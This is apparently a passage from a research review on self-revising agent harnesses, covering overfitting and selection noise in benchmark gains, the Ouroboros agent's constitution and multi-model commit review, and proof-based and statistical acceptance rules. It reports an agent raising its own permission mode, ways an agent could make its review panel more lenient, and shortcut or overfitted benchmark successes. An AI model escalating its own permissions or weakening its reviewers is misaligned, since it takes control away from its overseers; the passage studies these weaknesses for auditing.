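The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent revised its harness while playing, and its score with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5. It wrote about 11 tools per game, such as one for comparing two screens, and used them about 130 times. But the agent adapted each harness to the game used to score it, so these results don't show whether the tools would help with any other game.

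### Selection noise

A score can also be too high when no edit contains a shortcut. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The standard error of an agent's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the mean. The best agent will therefore score about 66%, which is 16 points too high. If it attempts the same tasks again, we should expect 50%.

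The example has the same number of agents as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run and the same number of tasks as its first two test stages. Real tasks are less random, because an agent solves some of them every time and others never. If 30 of the 60 tasks are predictable in this way and the rest are coin flips, the standard error falls to 4.6 points and the best score is about 11 points too high. Using more tasks also reduces the excess, to about 9 points with 200 coin-flip tasks.

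Luck can also produce a convincing record of improvement. Suppose an agent makes 80 edits that do nothing, and the acceptance rule keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far. The first edit has an almost even chance of beating the original, the second has about one chance in three of beating both, and so on. The expected number of accepted edits is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/81, or about four. In the log, the score would climb from around 50% to around 66% in four steps, each supported by a test result.

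In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's method on programming problems. The agent it selected had solved 11 of 15 tasks (73.3%), but scored only 53.3% when they tested it again. When they removed the significance test from their own system, it registered false progress in 62% to 76% of rounds after real improvement had stopped, so it kept running until it reached its limit. Two changes without a measurable benefit entered its archive, and one of them had never run.

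Running an agent on the same tasks again shows whether its score was due to luck, but not whether its harness contains memorised answers. A harness that contains the number of records in one task's database, for example, will do well on that task every time, so researchers need new tasks to detect memorisation.

### Held-out gains in other studies

Several studies report that evolved harnesses improve results on new tasks. Luo and colleagues found gains of 9.2 to 15.4 points on six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, where the score rose from 36.1% to 45.4%. Their system, HarnessBank, evolves the harness of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and uses a statistical acceptance rule. The researchers ran the initial and evolved harnesses three times each on the same held-out tasks and compared the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled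 out. The score also rose by 5.1 points on a seventh benchmark, SWE-bench, but this could be chance because there were only 26 tasks.

Much of the improvement came from fixing one common failure. The Qwen model would use up its budget on reasoning and return an empty answer, and the evolved harness could recover from this. Such a fix helps on any task where the failure occurs, but it may not help another model. On competition maths, the changes that had gained Qwen 11.7 points did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which tended to reason too little.

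HarnessBank also did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, which achieved a statistically clear gain on one of five benchmarks. But the comparison seems uneven, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote HarnessBank's edits, while the much weaker Qwen model wrote the competing methods' edits.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet, but its evidence is weaker than its headline claim. The researchers used 94 command-line tasks for evolution and 41 others for testing, with one attempt per task. With Opus 4.8, the evolved harness solved 28 of the 41 test tasks (68.3%), Claude Code solved 27 (65.9%), and the original Monet harness solved 25. The evolved harness therefore beat Claude Code by one task, and the difference was not significant in the researchers' own test.

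The same experiment shows overfitting. During evolution, the score on the training subset rose from 50.5% to 100%, more than 30 points above the held-out result. Four high-scoring versions each solved 24 to 27 of the held-out tasks, and the version that did best on the training tasks did not do best on the held-out ones.

DarwinX's largest gain was in web browsing. Zhang, Dai and colleagues evolved the harness on 300 artificial tasks and tested it on 1,260 others, where the success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, too large a gain to be explained by luck. However, people had already built a browsing harness that reached 86.1% with the same foundation model, so most of the improvement only matched existing work.

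Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, tried to prevent overfitting by restricting the edits their system could make. It could not write rules that name a particular task, test or private function, or add code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. They evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450, where the score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%. With AHE, the method that Wang and colleagues had tested, the score rose to 54.7%.

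AHE gained 9 points on the 50 tasks used for evolution but only 3.1 on the held-out tasks, so about two-thirds of its gain did not carry over. HarnessCompass gained 12 points on the evolution tasks and 8.8 on the held-out ones. However, one addition to HarnessCompass, which let the agent comment on its own harness, raised the score on the evolution tasks from 62% to 66% while the held-out score fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. The addition apparently led to edits that suited only the evolution tasks, although a drop of 2.6 points could be partly chance. A later step that merged the edits and removed redundant ones raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

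Evolving an agent on several kinds of work at once should make a narrow fix less likely to help. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) took tasks from five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and others covering customer service in banking and questions about old Treasury documents. Each of five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each benchmark. The model then edited the harness while running on it.

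On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

| Study | Harness or model | Held-out tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | AHE, average of three models | 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
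| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | AHE | 450 from SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | HarnessCompass | the same 450 | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | HarnessBank | Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1% | 45.4% |
| Zhang, Dai and colleagues | DarwinX with Opus 4.8 | 41 command-line tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | five benchmarks | 55.7% | 60.6% |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Luna | five benchmarks | 46.5% | 37.2% |

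### Tasks that become harder

A fixed set of tasks also stops giving useful information once an agent can solve most of them. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the tasks change along with the agent. Their agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker is in protected files, so an agent can rewrite its own methods but cannot change how its proofs are judged.

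The agents worked on 76 problems at a time. After each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of them, the system could retire up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced a retired problem with a harder one if the best agent had mastered at least 70% of the retired problem's difficulty level, and otherwise with a new problem from the same level. A fix that works for only one problem therefore stops helping once that problem is retired.

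Because the problems change, raw scores from different generations are not comparable. Li and colleagues re-run the best agent on the new set and multiply all later scores by a coefficient:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's score on the old set and $r_{t+1}$ its score on the new one. If the score drops from 40% to 32%, the coefficient rises from 1 to 1.25. Selection noise can inflate the coefficient, because the best agent's first score was probably raised a little by luck and would have fallen somewhat even on equally hard problems. After 15 generations the coefficient reached about 3.2.

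The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 held-out problems. The best agent from the run with changing problems solved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from a run with fixed problems.

The comparison favours the first run, because Li and colleagues tested nine of its agents on the held-out problems and only two from the other run. If the agents within each run were equally good, picking the top scorer from each would explain about 3 of the 13 points by chance. A larger doubt is that each condition had only one run. By generation 2, when the coefficient was only about 1.1, the run with changing problems already had an agent that solved 38.9% of the held-out problems. Much of the advantage therefore appeared before the problems had become much harder, and it may have come from a good early edit.

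### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. AHE gained nothing on 34 held-out tasks and 3.1 points on 450, but the smaller experiment could not have detected a 3-point gain. The two results could both come from a method that overfits heavily but still helps a little.

The starting harness probably matters more. Xu's first version had 49 lines and passed command output to the model in full. On one benchmark that Xu had kept out of the evolution, this made the agent crash on 65 tasks. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and solved 57 of them, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four unseen benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out.

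The larger gains thus tend to come from repairing a frequent, general failure, like Qwen's empty answers or the missing browsing skills in DarwinX. Once such failures are fixed, the remaining ones may be mostly on tasks that the model itself can't do, and then further changes to the harness can do little except fit the peculiarities of those tasks. This could explain the flat result on Terminal-Bench, but Xu's method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 29 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks from 66.7% to 84.7%. Like Xu, Wang and colleagues started from a minimal harness, but they used older models and showed them the same 45 tasks in every round.

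Gains also depend on the ability of the model that writes the edits. In Xu's experiments, the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old parts of the conversation to save space. When the agent took longer because it had lost information, Luna attributed this to useless repetition and changed the code to delete even more. Over several rounds, it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

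Held-out tasks also vary in how much they differ from the tasks used to evolve the agent. The 450 tasks in the HarnessCompass test were new, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had split the benchmark at random, and 231 of its 500 tasks come from a single project, Django. A rule that suits Django could raise scores on both parts of the split. Gains on a different benchmark are stronger evidence that a harness has improved in general.

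### An agent's score and its descendants

Scores are also a poor guide to which agent to revise next. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, builds on the finding that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be, so it judges agents by their descendants.

Selection noise alone would weaken the link. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the noise in the earlier example, the correlation between score and ability is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. A parent's score could not predict its child's ability any better than that, even if every child inherited its parent's ability exactly. Pooling descendants' results reduces the noise. Ten descendants with 60 tasks each provide 600 results, which lowers the standard error to about 2 points.

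Some edits also help only later. A clearer error log may not help the agent solve any more tasks, but it can improve every later diagnosis. An auditor tracing a good agent's origins should therefore examine its low-scoring ancestors too, such as the two behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

### What overfitting does to an audit

An overfitted harness contains rules whose purpose is hard to see. Someone who finds an instruction to check for 11 records can't tell why the number is 11 unless the log identifies the task that prompted the rule. Deleting the rule seems risky, so it tends to stay in the harness.

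In early runs, Xu saw the harness accumulate such rules, which held only for individual tasks. Later experiments limited new lines, from 500 in the first round down to 100 in the fifth, but did not limit deletions. The harness for GPT-5.6 Sol still grew from 49 lines to 430, and to 524 after two more rounds on a new benchmark. After five rounds, the harnesses for the four models ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines.

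The restrictions in HarnessCompass would also help a human reviewer. Every rule must include the condition under which it applies, and advice must go in prompts or memory, with code used only for new abilities. A reviewer can search for task names and check whether each condition makes sense. But the restrictions are instructions in the meta agent's prompt, and the meta agent may not follow them. A rule can also avoid every forbidden name and still help with only one task.

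Once an agent has overfitted to the test tasks, its score on them is no longer good evidence that a change is useful. A lineage entry such as "accepted, plus five points" is weak evidence of improvement until the gain has been repeated on new tasks. Held-out tasks become unreliable in the same way if the developers test every version on them and keep the best, because the tasks are then being used for selection.

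A good average score can also hide a serious fault. In Xu's last round with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added a rule that made one category of tasks in a mobile-app simulation impossible to complete. The system had re-run 20 older tasks to prevent performance on them from dropping, but none belonged to that category. The score on the mobile-app benchmark fell from 47% to 38%, which Xu discovered only by re-testing the finished harness on the earlier benchmarks.

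The Lean agents did not become easier to inspect as their scores rose. Li and colleagues required every proof attempt to include a structured account of its intermediate steps. They recorded the quality of these accounts but did not reward it. The quality stayed roughly the same while the agents solved far more problems.

Research from September 2026 found that flaws an agent learns from tampered evaluation tasks often persist through later revisions. To find the edits that a faulty task prompted, an auditor needs a lineage that records the tasks behind each change.

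## Ouroboros: a size rule and a review of every commit

Most of the agents described so far keep an edit if it passes the tests or raises a score, however hard the resulting code is to read. Ouroboros, an agent that Anton Razzhigaev released in February 2026, adds two controls on the code itself. A written rule limits the program's size, and several language models review changes before they take effect. The paper *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, August 2026) describes the system and a copy called Hope that had been revising itself for 161 days.

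### The constitution and the protected files

The agent's constitution is a text file of numbered principles. The harness puts it into the model's prompt for every task, and reviewers judge each change against it. Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros* (2026), the front page of the first version, lists nine principles. One is to make a single coherent change per cycle and save it as a commit, and another is to keep the code minimal. The first principle, on the agent's own agency, overrides the rest when they conflict, so keeping the program small was never the top priority. According to the same page, the agent went through more than 30 revision cycles in its first 24 hours without human intervention.

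A model can misread or ignore a principle, and the developers later added restrictions in code. joi-lab's *Ouroboros*, the front page of the desktop edition, describes three modes the owner can choose. In light mode, the agent cannot edit its own code. In advanced mode, it can edit most of its code but not the protected files, which include the constitution, safety files, build scripts and version-control code. In pro mode, it can edit those too, but model reviewers still have to approve the result. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode applied to each commit.

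In April 2026, while working on a video tool, the agent demonstrated a way to raise its own mode. The developers changed the program to store the mode it started in and refuse a higher one. They also had it scan the agent's commands and scripts for possible attempts to change the mode. They acknowledged in the release notes that disguised code could get past this scan, which leaves a model's judgement as the last defence. They planned to move the settings out of the agent's folder so that the operating system could protect them.

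### One change, from edit to restart

The agent edits its files and marks the changes it wants to commit. Automatic checks cover version numbers, private data and file sizes. The harness then computes a fingerprint of the marked changes before and after a panel of models reviews them. If the fingerprints differ, the code changed during the review and the commit fails. Any new edit also invalidates the earlier review. In a setting called max, another model examines the whole repository to check whether the change fits.

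The notes for a release of 24 April 2026 describe how one change was reviewed. The header of the chat page covered the first message on phones, so the change gave narrow screens their own layout. Somebody tested it at two phone sizes on all eight pages of the app. Claude Opus 4.6, which reviewed the whole repository, approved every item on its checklist. But the three models on the panel blocked the change because it did not raise the version number, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also objected that the project was no longer internally consistent. The corrected change raised the version number everywhere it appears and added the phone layout to the architecture document.

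A committed change takes effect when a separate launcher stops the old process and starts the program from the new code. The new version then handles the next task and makes the next edit. If it crashes, the system can go back to an earlier reviewed state without another review.

The reviewers' objections in this case kept the version history and documentation accurate, which helps traceability, but none concerned the layout code. The notes record what the reviewers rejected and how the change was corrected. Few of the other systems described so far keep a comparable record.

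### Why the rule referred to a context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Under the first version's minimalism principle, the entire codebase was supposed to fit in one context window, with about 1,000 lines per module. A line of code takes very roughly ten tokens, so a module of that size takes about 10,000. A million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, less the space taken up by instructions and the answer.

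The module limit keeps the code around an edit short enough to read together with the edit. The limit on the whole program lets the reviewer check the edit against everything else. In the earlier example of a path check with three copies, a prompt containing the entire program would include the unfixed copy, although the model might still fail to notice it. Once the program outgrows the context window, the reviewer sees only a selection of files and cannot find a fault in one that was left out.

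This limit suits models much better than people. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 500 hours to read 100,000 lines. The limit also rises whenever a model with a larger context window comes out, even if nobody changes the constitution.

### From one window to a "complexity budget"

The original wording was still in place on 10 April 2026. On 26 April, the project adopted a rewritten constitution. Two days later, joi-lab's summary of the principle included "reviewable size budgets" but no longer mentioned a context window. The release notes for the rewrite mention this principle only as one of several that were renumbered. In the August paper's summary, every module must be justified under a "complexity budget". Neither summary contains a number, though the full text may be more specific.

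The size limits are in the code, and one of them changed in May. Razzhigaev and Kaznacheev's *Ouroboros* (2026), a later copy of the desktop edition's front page, describes a test that failed if the program had more than 1,731 functions. New functions for restarts and updates pushed the count past this number, and the release of 5 May raised the limit to 2,000. The limits on individual modules and functions stayed the same. The test forced a visible decision, which yoyo's loop never does. But raising the limit took one small edit, and the release notes do not name the file that contains it as protected.

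The published evidence on size is thin, and each figure measures something different.

| Date in 2026 | Wording of the rule | Evidence of size |
|---|---|---|
| February | Entire codebase in one context window, about 1,000 lines per module | – |
| Early April | The same | About 580,000 tokens for a full self-review |
| Early May | "Reviewable size budgets" | More than 1,731 functions |
| August | Modules justified under a "complexity budget" | 175,755 lines (Hope) |

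In a full self-review, the agent sends its code, prompts, documentation and core memory files to a model with a million-token context window. In early April this material came to 1.54 million tokens, mainly because the harness was including images as if they were text. Without the images it came to about 580,000, so the program was still well within the size rule.

Hope exceeded this limit. At ten tokens a line, its 175,755 lines would take about 1.8 million tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that its self-reviews started to fail. The reviewing model appeared to be unavailable, but the agent traced the failures to the material having outgrown the context window. It left the program large and wrote code that selects a limited set of files, giving priority to those most connected to the rest. This is sensible, since a fault in a central file can affect many others. But a script that no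 other file imports is likely to be left out, and the reviewer can no longer check an edit against the whole program.

The limit on modules lasted longer, partly because it is easy to meet by splitting files. In April, for example, the code that coordinates the reviewers was moved to a new file to keep another file under 1,000 lines. As with yoyo, splitting files doesn't reduce the total amount of code.

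The project's history changed in a similar way. The constitution allows only five recent patch releases on the front page, and each release records which older entry it removed. The removed entries remain in version control. But the rule doesn't limit the length of an entry, and the entry about raising the mode runs to hundreds of words in a single table cell.

So the project dropped the limit on the whole program from its summary and kept the module limit at least into May, but it loosened the only total we can follow in its release notes. A person or the agent could have made these changes. The size rule has always been outside the constitution's protected core, which consists of principles 0 to 4. It was first principle 5 and is now principle 7. In pro mode, the agent can propose new wording, and the model reviewers decide whether to accept it. We can't tell from the notes whether a person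 or the agent wrote the April version. The constitution was also sometimes changed to match the code. In March, for example, a release amended it because the app already let owners make reviews non-binding.

Anyone who owns a copy of *Ouroboros* can change all of its rules. One user's version has a new constitution of 18 sections, whose summary contains no size rule. In that version, model review is optional, and the user must approve each improvement unless they turn approval off. In February, the original agent had declared that no command, even its creator's, could delete its core documents, but whoever owns the files can still replace them.

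### Hope: 161 days of revisions

Hope has run since February 2026 and talks to people through seven channels, including Telegram, email and voice calls. By 6 August it had dealt with about 3,600 people and 222,474 public messages, and its developers had spent $110,600 on model calls for all of its activities. It had made 1,085 commits to its own code, nearly seven a day. If it had started with no code, its code would have grown by about 1,090 lines a day. The actual average must have been somewhat lower, perhaps close to yoyo's 930.

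People can point out faults and suggest features, but the agent decides which suggestions to pursue. An operator controls the budget, the choice of models and an emergency stop. The agent wrote 94.2% of the commits. People don't routinely approve changes in this deployment, so the models' review is the main check on whether an edit is sound.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed attempts and a "recent" block rate of 63.5%. If reviewers had blocked 63.5% of all attempts, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either reviewers blocked a much smaller share in earlier months, or many commits did not go through a recorded review. This difference matters a great deal to an auditor, who can't tell from the published totals which explanation is right.

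The agent can correct a blocked change and submit it again, so a high block rate also doesn't mean that most changes were bad. A rate of 63.5% means about 2.7 attempts for every one that passes, which could happen even if the reviewers never permanently rejected a change. Some of the blocks may be for problems as small as a missing version number.

The agent also keeps a register of recurring faults, with a cause and a structural fix for each type. By August it listed 40 types and 659 recurrences, or about 16 per type. That is fairly high for a register meant to prevent whole classes of error, although many of the recurrences may have come before the fix. In one fault that the paper describes, Hope occasionally sent the same message twice. People noticed this, and the agent found the code path that caused it and added a check for exact duplicates. The agent discovered the failing self-reviews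 by itself. On another occasion, nearly all of its uncommitted files disappeared, and its existing rescue mechanism responded before an operator reset the system. The developers recorded no attempt to resist a shutdown.

### Scores from frozen versions

The paper also reports benchmark results, which the developers measured themselves with the official scoring programs.

| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Best comparison given | Same foundation model? |
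|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.7% | Claude Code, 83.8% | No |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 90.7% | Intelligence-Indeed, 90.2% | Not stated |
| CL-Bench (learning across tasks) | 0.230 | Plain conversation history, 0.196 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.2% | Codex, 59.4% | Yes |
| GAIA (research questions) | 78.2% | Claude Code, 78.8% | Yes |

The Terminal-Bench figure excludes one success that the developers' own audit found to be a shortcut. They put the result about two standard errors above Claude Code's, but they treat Claude Code's score as exact. Including the uncertainty in both scores reduces the gap to about 1.2 standard errors. The two systems also used different models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the difference may not come from the harness. On SWE-bench Pro and GAIA, where the systems used the same models, Ouroboros did about as well as its competitors.

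These scores are weak evidence about Hope because they come from frozen versions on a separate lineage, with self-revision switched off. The paper also doesn't compare an early version with a later one on the same tasks and model, so it can't show whether the revisions improved the agent. It does show that a harness with this kind of history can compete with commercial ones.

### What the reviewers found and missed

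Models can find serious faults. Version 5.0.0 of the desktop edition, released on 25 April, added a marketplace for new skills. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the release in three rounds. The first round produced 21 findings, including a way to run hostile scripts in the app, a way for the uninstall command to reach files outside its folder, and a weakness to small archives that expand to an enormous size. The second round produced four more findings and the third produced none. The three faults described here are well-known types of security fault, and the models' training data probably included many examples of them.

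The agent could still raise its own mode after all three rounds, and the developers had to fix this a day later. The fault was specific to this program, and to find it, a reviewer had to notice that a setting meant to restrict the agent was stored where the agent could change it.

In another case, all three reviewers warned, in two successive rounds, that a build script contained one developer's signing identity. The finding was only advisory, so it could not stop version 5.1.0 from going out. The macOS build failed after 190 seconds because the identity did not match the certificate.

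Reviewers also can't judge what the harness doesn't show them. From the first import until 21 April, the repository contained 37 files, about 14 megabytes in all, that no part of the program used. The harness skipped the folders containing them when it assembled the text for a review of the whole repository, so the reviewer never saw them.

Several reviewers are much more useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose one fault in ten is of a kind that none of them can recognise, and each misses 11% of the others. Each model still misses about 20% overall, but all three miss the same fault about 10% of the time.

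Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. In some configurations they almost certainly do. If the owner of the desktop edition has access only to OpenAI's or only to Anthropic's models, the default panel consists of the agent's main model and two copies of a smaller one from the same company. If the owner has assigned the same model to both roles, all three reviewers are copies of the model that wrote the code.

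Faulty code is also more likely to pass if the agent submits it repeatedly. If a panel catches a certain fault in 80% of reviews, code with that fault has a 67% chance ($1 - 0.8^5$) of passing at least once in five attempts. The agent may resubmit the fault without trying to deceive anyone, for example while correcting other objections. The desktop edition reduces this risk by keeping a list of unresolved findings, which a preliminary reviewer has to go through in later attempts, though the list can't include a fault that every reviewer has missed.

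The developers answer that review is one control among several. The version history lets people undo a change, the agent does not control the spending limit, and the launcher handles the emergency stop before the agent can process it. These controls can limit the damage from a bad edit, but only after somebody notices the damage. An edit that makes the program harder to understand but leaves it working would not trigger any of them.

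### Letting the agent choose its reviewers

An agent that can edit its list of reviewers can weaken the review without changing the rule that requires it. In February, an ordinary release made Claude Sonnet 4.6 the agent's default model and changed the review panel to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With these defaults, one of the three reviewers was the same model that wrote the code, although the notes for two later releases list Claude Opus 4.6 in that reviewer's place.

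The panel can become more lenient without bad intentions. Suppose one model blocks 60% of attempts and another blocks 30%. An agent that wants to finish more improvements will see the second as faster and cheaper, and its own statistics won't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes. Each replacement can look reasonable, and a later auditor would find only that more changes passed.

Razzhigaev and colleagues treat this as a safety problem in its own right, because a change of model can alter what an agent refuses to do, how easily hostile text can manipulate it and how much it costs, while the interface looks the same. In their system, the choice of models goes through the operator's separate channel and counts as a configuration change to be audited. The record of each reviewed change includes the models and the review setting. A review panel can't approve a change if too few of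 its members answer.

This design is reasonable because it lets an auditor look for a jump in the approval rate after a change of reviewers. It works only if the agent can't alter the settings or the record, and the April episode shows that such a boundary can fail. The design also gives the owner a good deal of discretion. In March, the desktop edition made review non-binding by default, so objections did not stop a commit. By August the panel could block commits in every setting, but the review of the whole repository still ran only in max mode. A useful experiment would be to add known faults to some of the changes and count how many each panel catches, as yoyo's mutation testing does for tests, but the paper doesn't report one.

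### Staying small by other means

Other projects give a person much less code to check. Loom, a self-revising agent of about 2,200 lines, promoted one of 17 autonomous revisions in March 2026, after tests and a review by a model. A person could read the whole program in about 11 hours, compared with nearly 880 for Hope, and checking one promoted revision takes little time. Accepting so few revisions slows the program's growth, and a person could check the model's review of every accepted change, which is much harder with Hope's seven commits a day. The low acceptance rate isn't evidence of a good filter, though, because the other 16 revisions may have included useful ones.

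Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, has instead tried generating a coding agent afresh from a short specification. People read and revise the specification rather than the code. Old workarounds can't pile up in a program that is thrown away each time, so bloat would have to appear in the specification, where it is easier to see. The agent's lineage becomes a series of changes to a short text.

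A specification leaves many things open. It may correctly require all file operations to stay inside `/work/`, but a generated program may implement that rule with the faulty path check shown earlier. The next version may get this right and make a different mistake elsewhere. Auditing the specification therefore establishes what the program should do, but auditors still have to test each version or read its code to find out whether it does so. Fixes also need to go into the specification or the tests, or the next version may lose them.

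In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent repeatedly edits a training script for a small language model and keeps changes that improve the result. Its written instructions are to prefer simpler code when results are equal and to count deleting code without losing performance as a success. The script is not the agent's own harness, but a self-revising agent's acceptance rule could include the same preference.

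In autoresearch, the preference for simpler code also applies when the agent decides whether to keep a change, so it may keep a change because it deletes code. The prompts in SlopCodeBench only told agents how to write code. The agent in autoresearch has to judge how much complexity a small gain justifies, rather than apply a fixed penalty per line. It can therefore accept a long but clear addition and reject a short, obscure one. However, the model that wrote the code also decides whether the code is simple enough.

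## From the Gödel machine to statistical tests: conditions for accepting a change

Ouroboros relies on its reviewers' judgement, and they can approve a change that makes the agent worse. A formal acceptance rule instead sets in advance what must be true of a change, or how strong the evidence for it must be. The strictest such rule requires a mathematical proof and predates coding agents by about two decades.

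### A proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher runs many short programs that can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it line by line. If a proof ends in a statement called the target theorem, the machine carries out the rewrite. In simplified form, the theorem is

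$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at time } t_1)$$

where $u$ is the utility, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the search might still find. Suppose the current program would earn 80 units of reward if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would earn 100. If continuing to search has an expected reward of 110, the theorem is false and the machine keeps searching, even though the rewrite would be an improvement. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function.

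The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's initial state (including its code) and the utility function. The environment can be uncertain, as long as the axioms specify which probability distributions are possible.

A reviewer would have to check the machine's axioms, but not the steps of its proofs. The machine can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of its own memory, so a proof cannot contain an incorrect step. But if the reward axioms give credit for closing bug reports rather than fixing bugs, a flawless proof can justify a harmful rewrite. The axioms also have to be consistent, because a contradiction would let the machine prove anything.

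The proof doesn't make the new program easier to read. A rewrite may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher, and leave the reviewer with unfamiliar code that comes with a guarantee. Requiring a proof protects performance if the axioms are right, but not readability, unless someone manages to include it in the utility function.

### Why coding agents can't supply the proof

Schmidhuber points out that the machine must ignore changes it cannot prove to be improvements, whether because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time or memory. Some proofs may be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either choice.

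Most useful edits to a harness are different. One example is the earlier rule that makes the agent try another command after three identical failures. Its value depends on what the foundation model returns under the rule, across all the tasks users will bring. The axioms could in principle include every weight in the model, but nobody knows how to prove from these billions of numbers that the model will fix more bugs with the rule. Nobody has reliable axioms for future bug reports either.

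In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify the same obstacle. They argue that formal reasoning can deal with chance, but that the required model and proof are hard to obtain for complex learning systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with benchmark scores, which provide no guarantee. Statistical tests restore part of the guarantee by limiting how often the system accepts a change that doesn't help.

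### Evidence of a gain on users' tasks

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the foundation model fixed and accept a change only if there is enough evidence that it raises the expected reward on users' tasks.

Their rule treats the tasks that the current agent fails separately from those it already solves. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate. $L$ is the amount that the candidate adds to the overall average through the failed tasks, and $D$ is the average size of the change, up or down, on the solved ones. In the worst case, every change on the solved tasks is a loss, so

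$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1 - Z)\,D$$

The system can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Under the Two-Gate rule, the estimate of $L$ must reach a threshold $\tau$, and the estimate of $D$ must not exceed a limit $\delta$. The gain must also stay positive after the rule subtracts the margins of error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0$$

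Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With margins of 0.02 for $L$, 0.02 for $Z$ and 0.03 for $D$, the guaranteed gain is 0.08 − 0.62 × 0.08, or about 0.03. If the designer raises $\delta$ to 0.10, the result falls just below zero and the rule accepts no changes.

The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the validation tasks are a fair sample of users' tasks, and that the mix of tasks doesn't depend on which agent is running. The last assumption could easily fail, since people tend to give a better agent harder work. Cai and colleagues offer a correction, but it requires a limit on this effect before the new agent goes into use. The system also needs fresh reference data after each accepted change, because the new agent fails on different tasks than the old one.

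If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than 5%, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the steps are not independent.

The rule treats the whole of $\delta$ as a possible loss, so it can't confirm any improvement once the agent's expected reward reaches $1 - (1 - Z)\delta - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the combined estimation error. With a failure rate $Z$ of 10%, $\delta$ at 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.06, this ceiling is 0.895, so an agent with an expected reward of 0.90 is past it. A second rule, Measured-margin, instead subtracts the losses observed for the candidate and can confirm some improvements beyond the ceiling. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains get smaller and take more evaluation to confirm.

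Cai and colleagues illustrated how a cautious test can reject changes that meet the target, using DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python. Three methods of proposing harness changes each produced 96 candidates. Two candidates from the first method and none from the other two passed a validation test with 48 tasks per setting. The researchers then ran all valid candidates three times each on 56 other tasks per setting, and estimated from these runs that between 26% and 39% of the candidates from each method met the target.

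These percentages are rough, with intervals as wide as 14% to 65%, but at least one rejected candidate seems to have been good. Its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 14.6 points in the original test, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the additional tasks.

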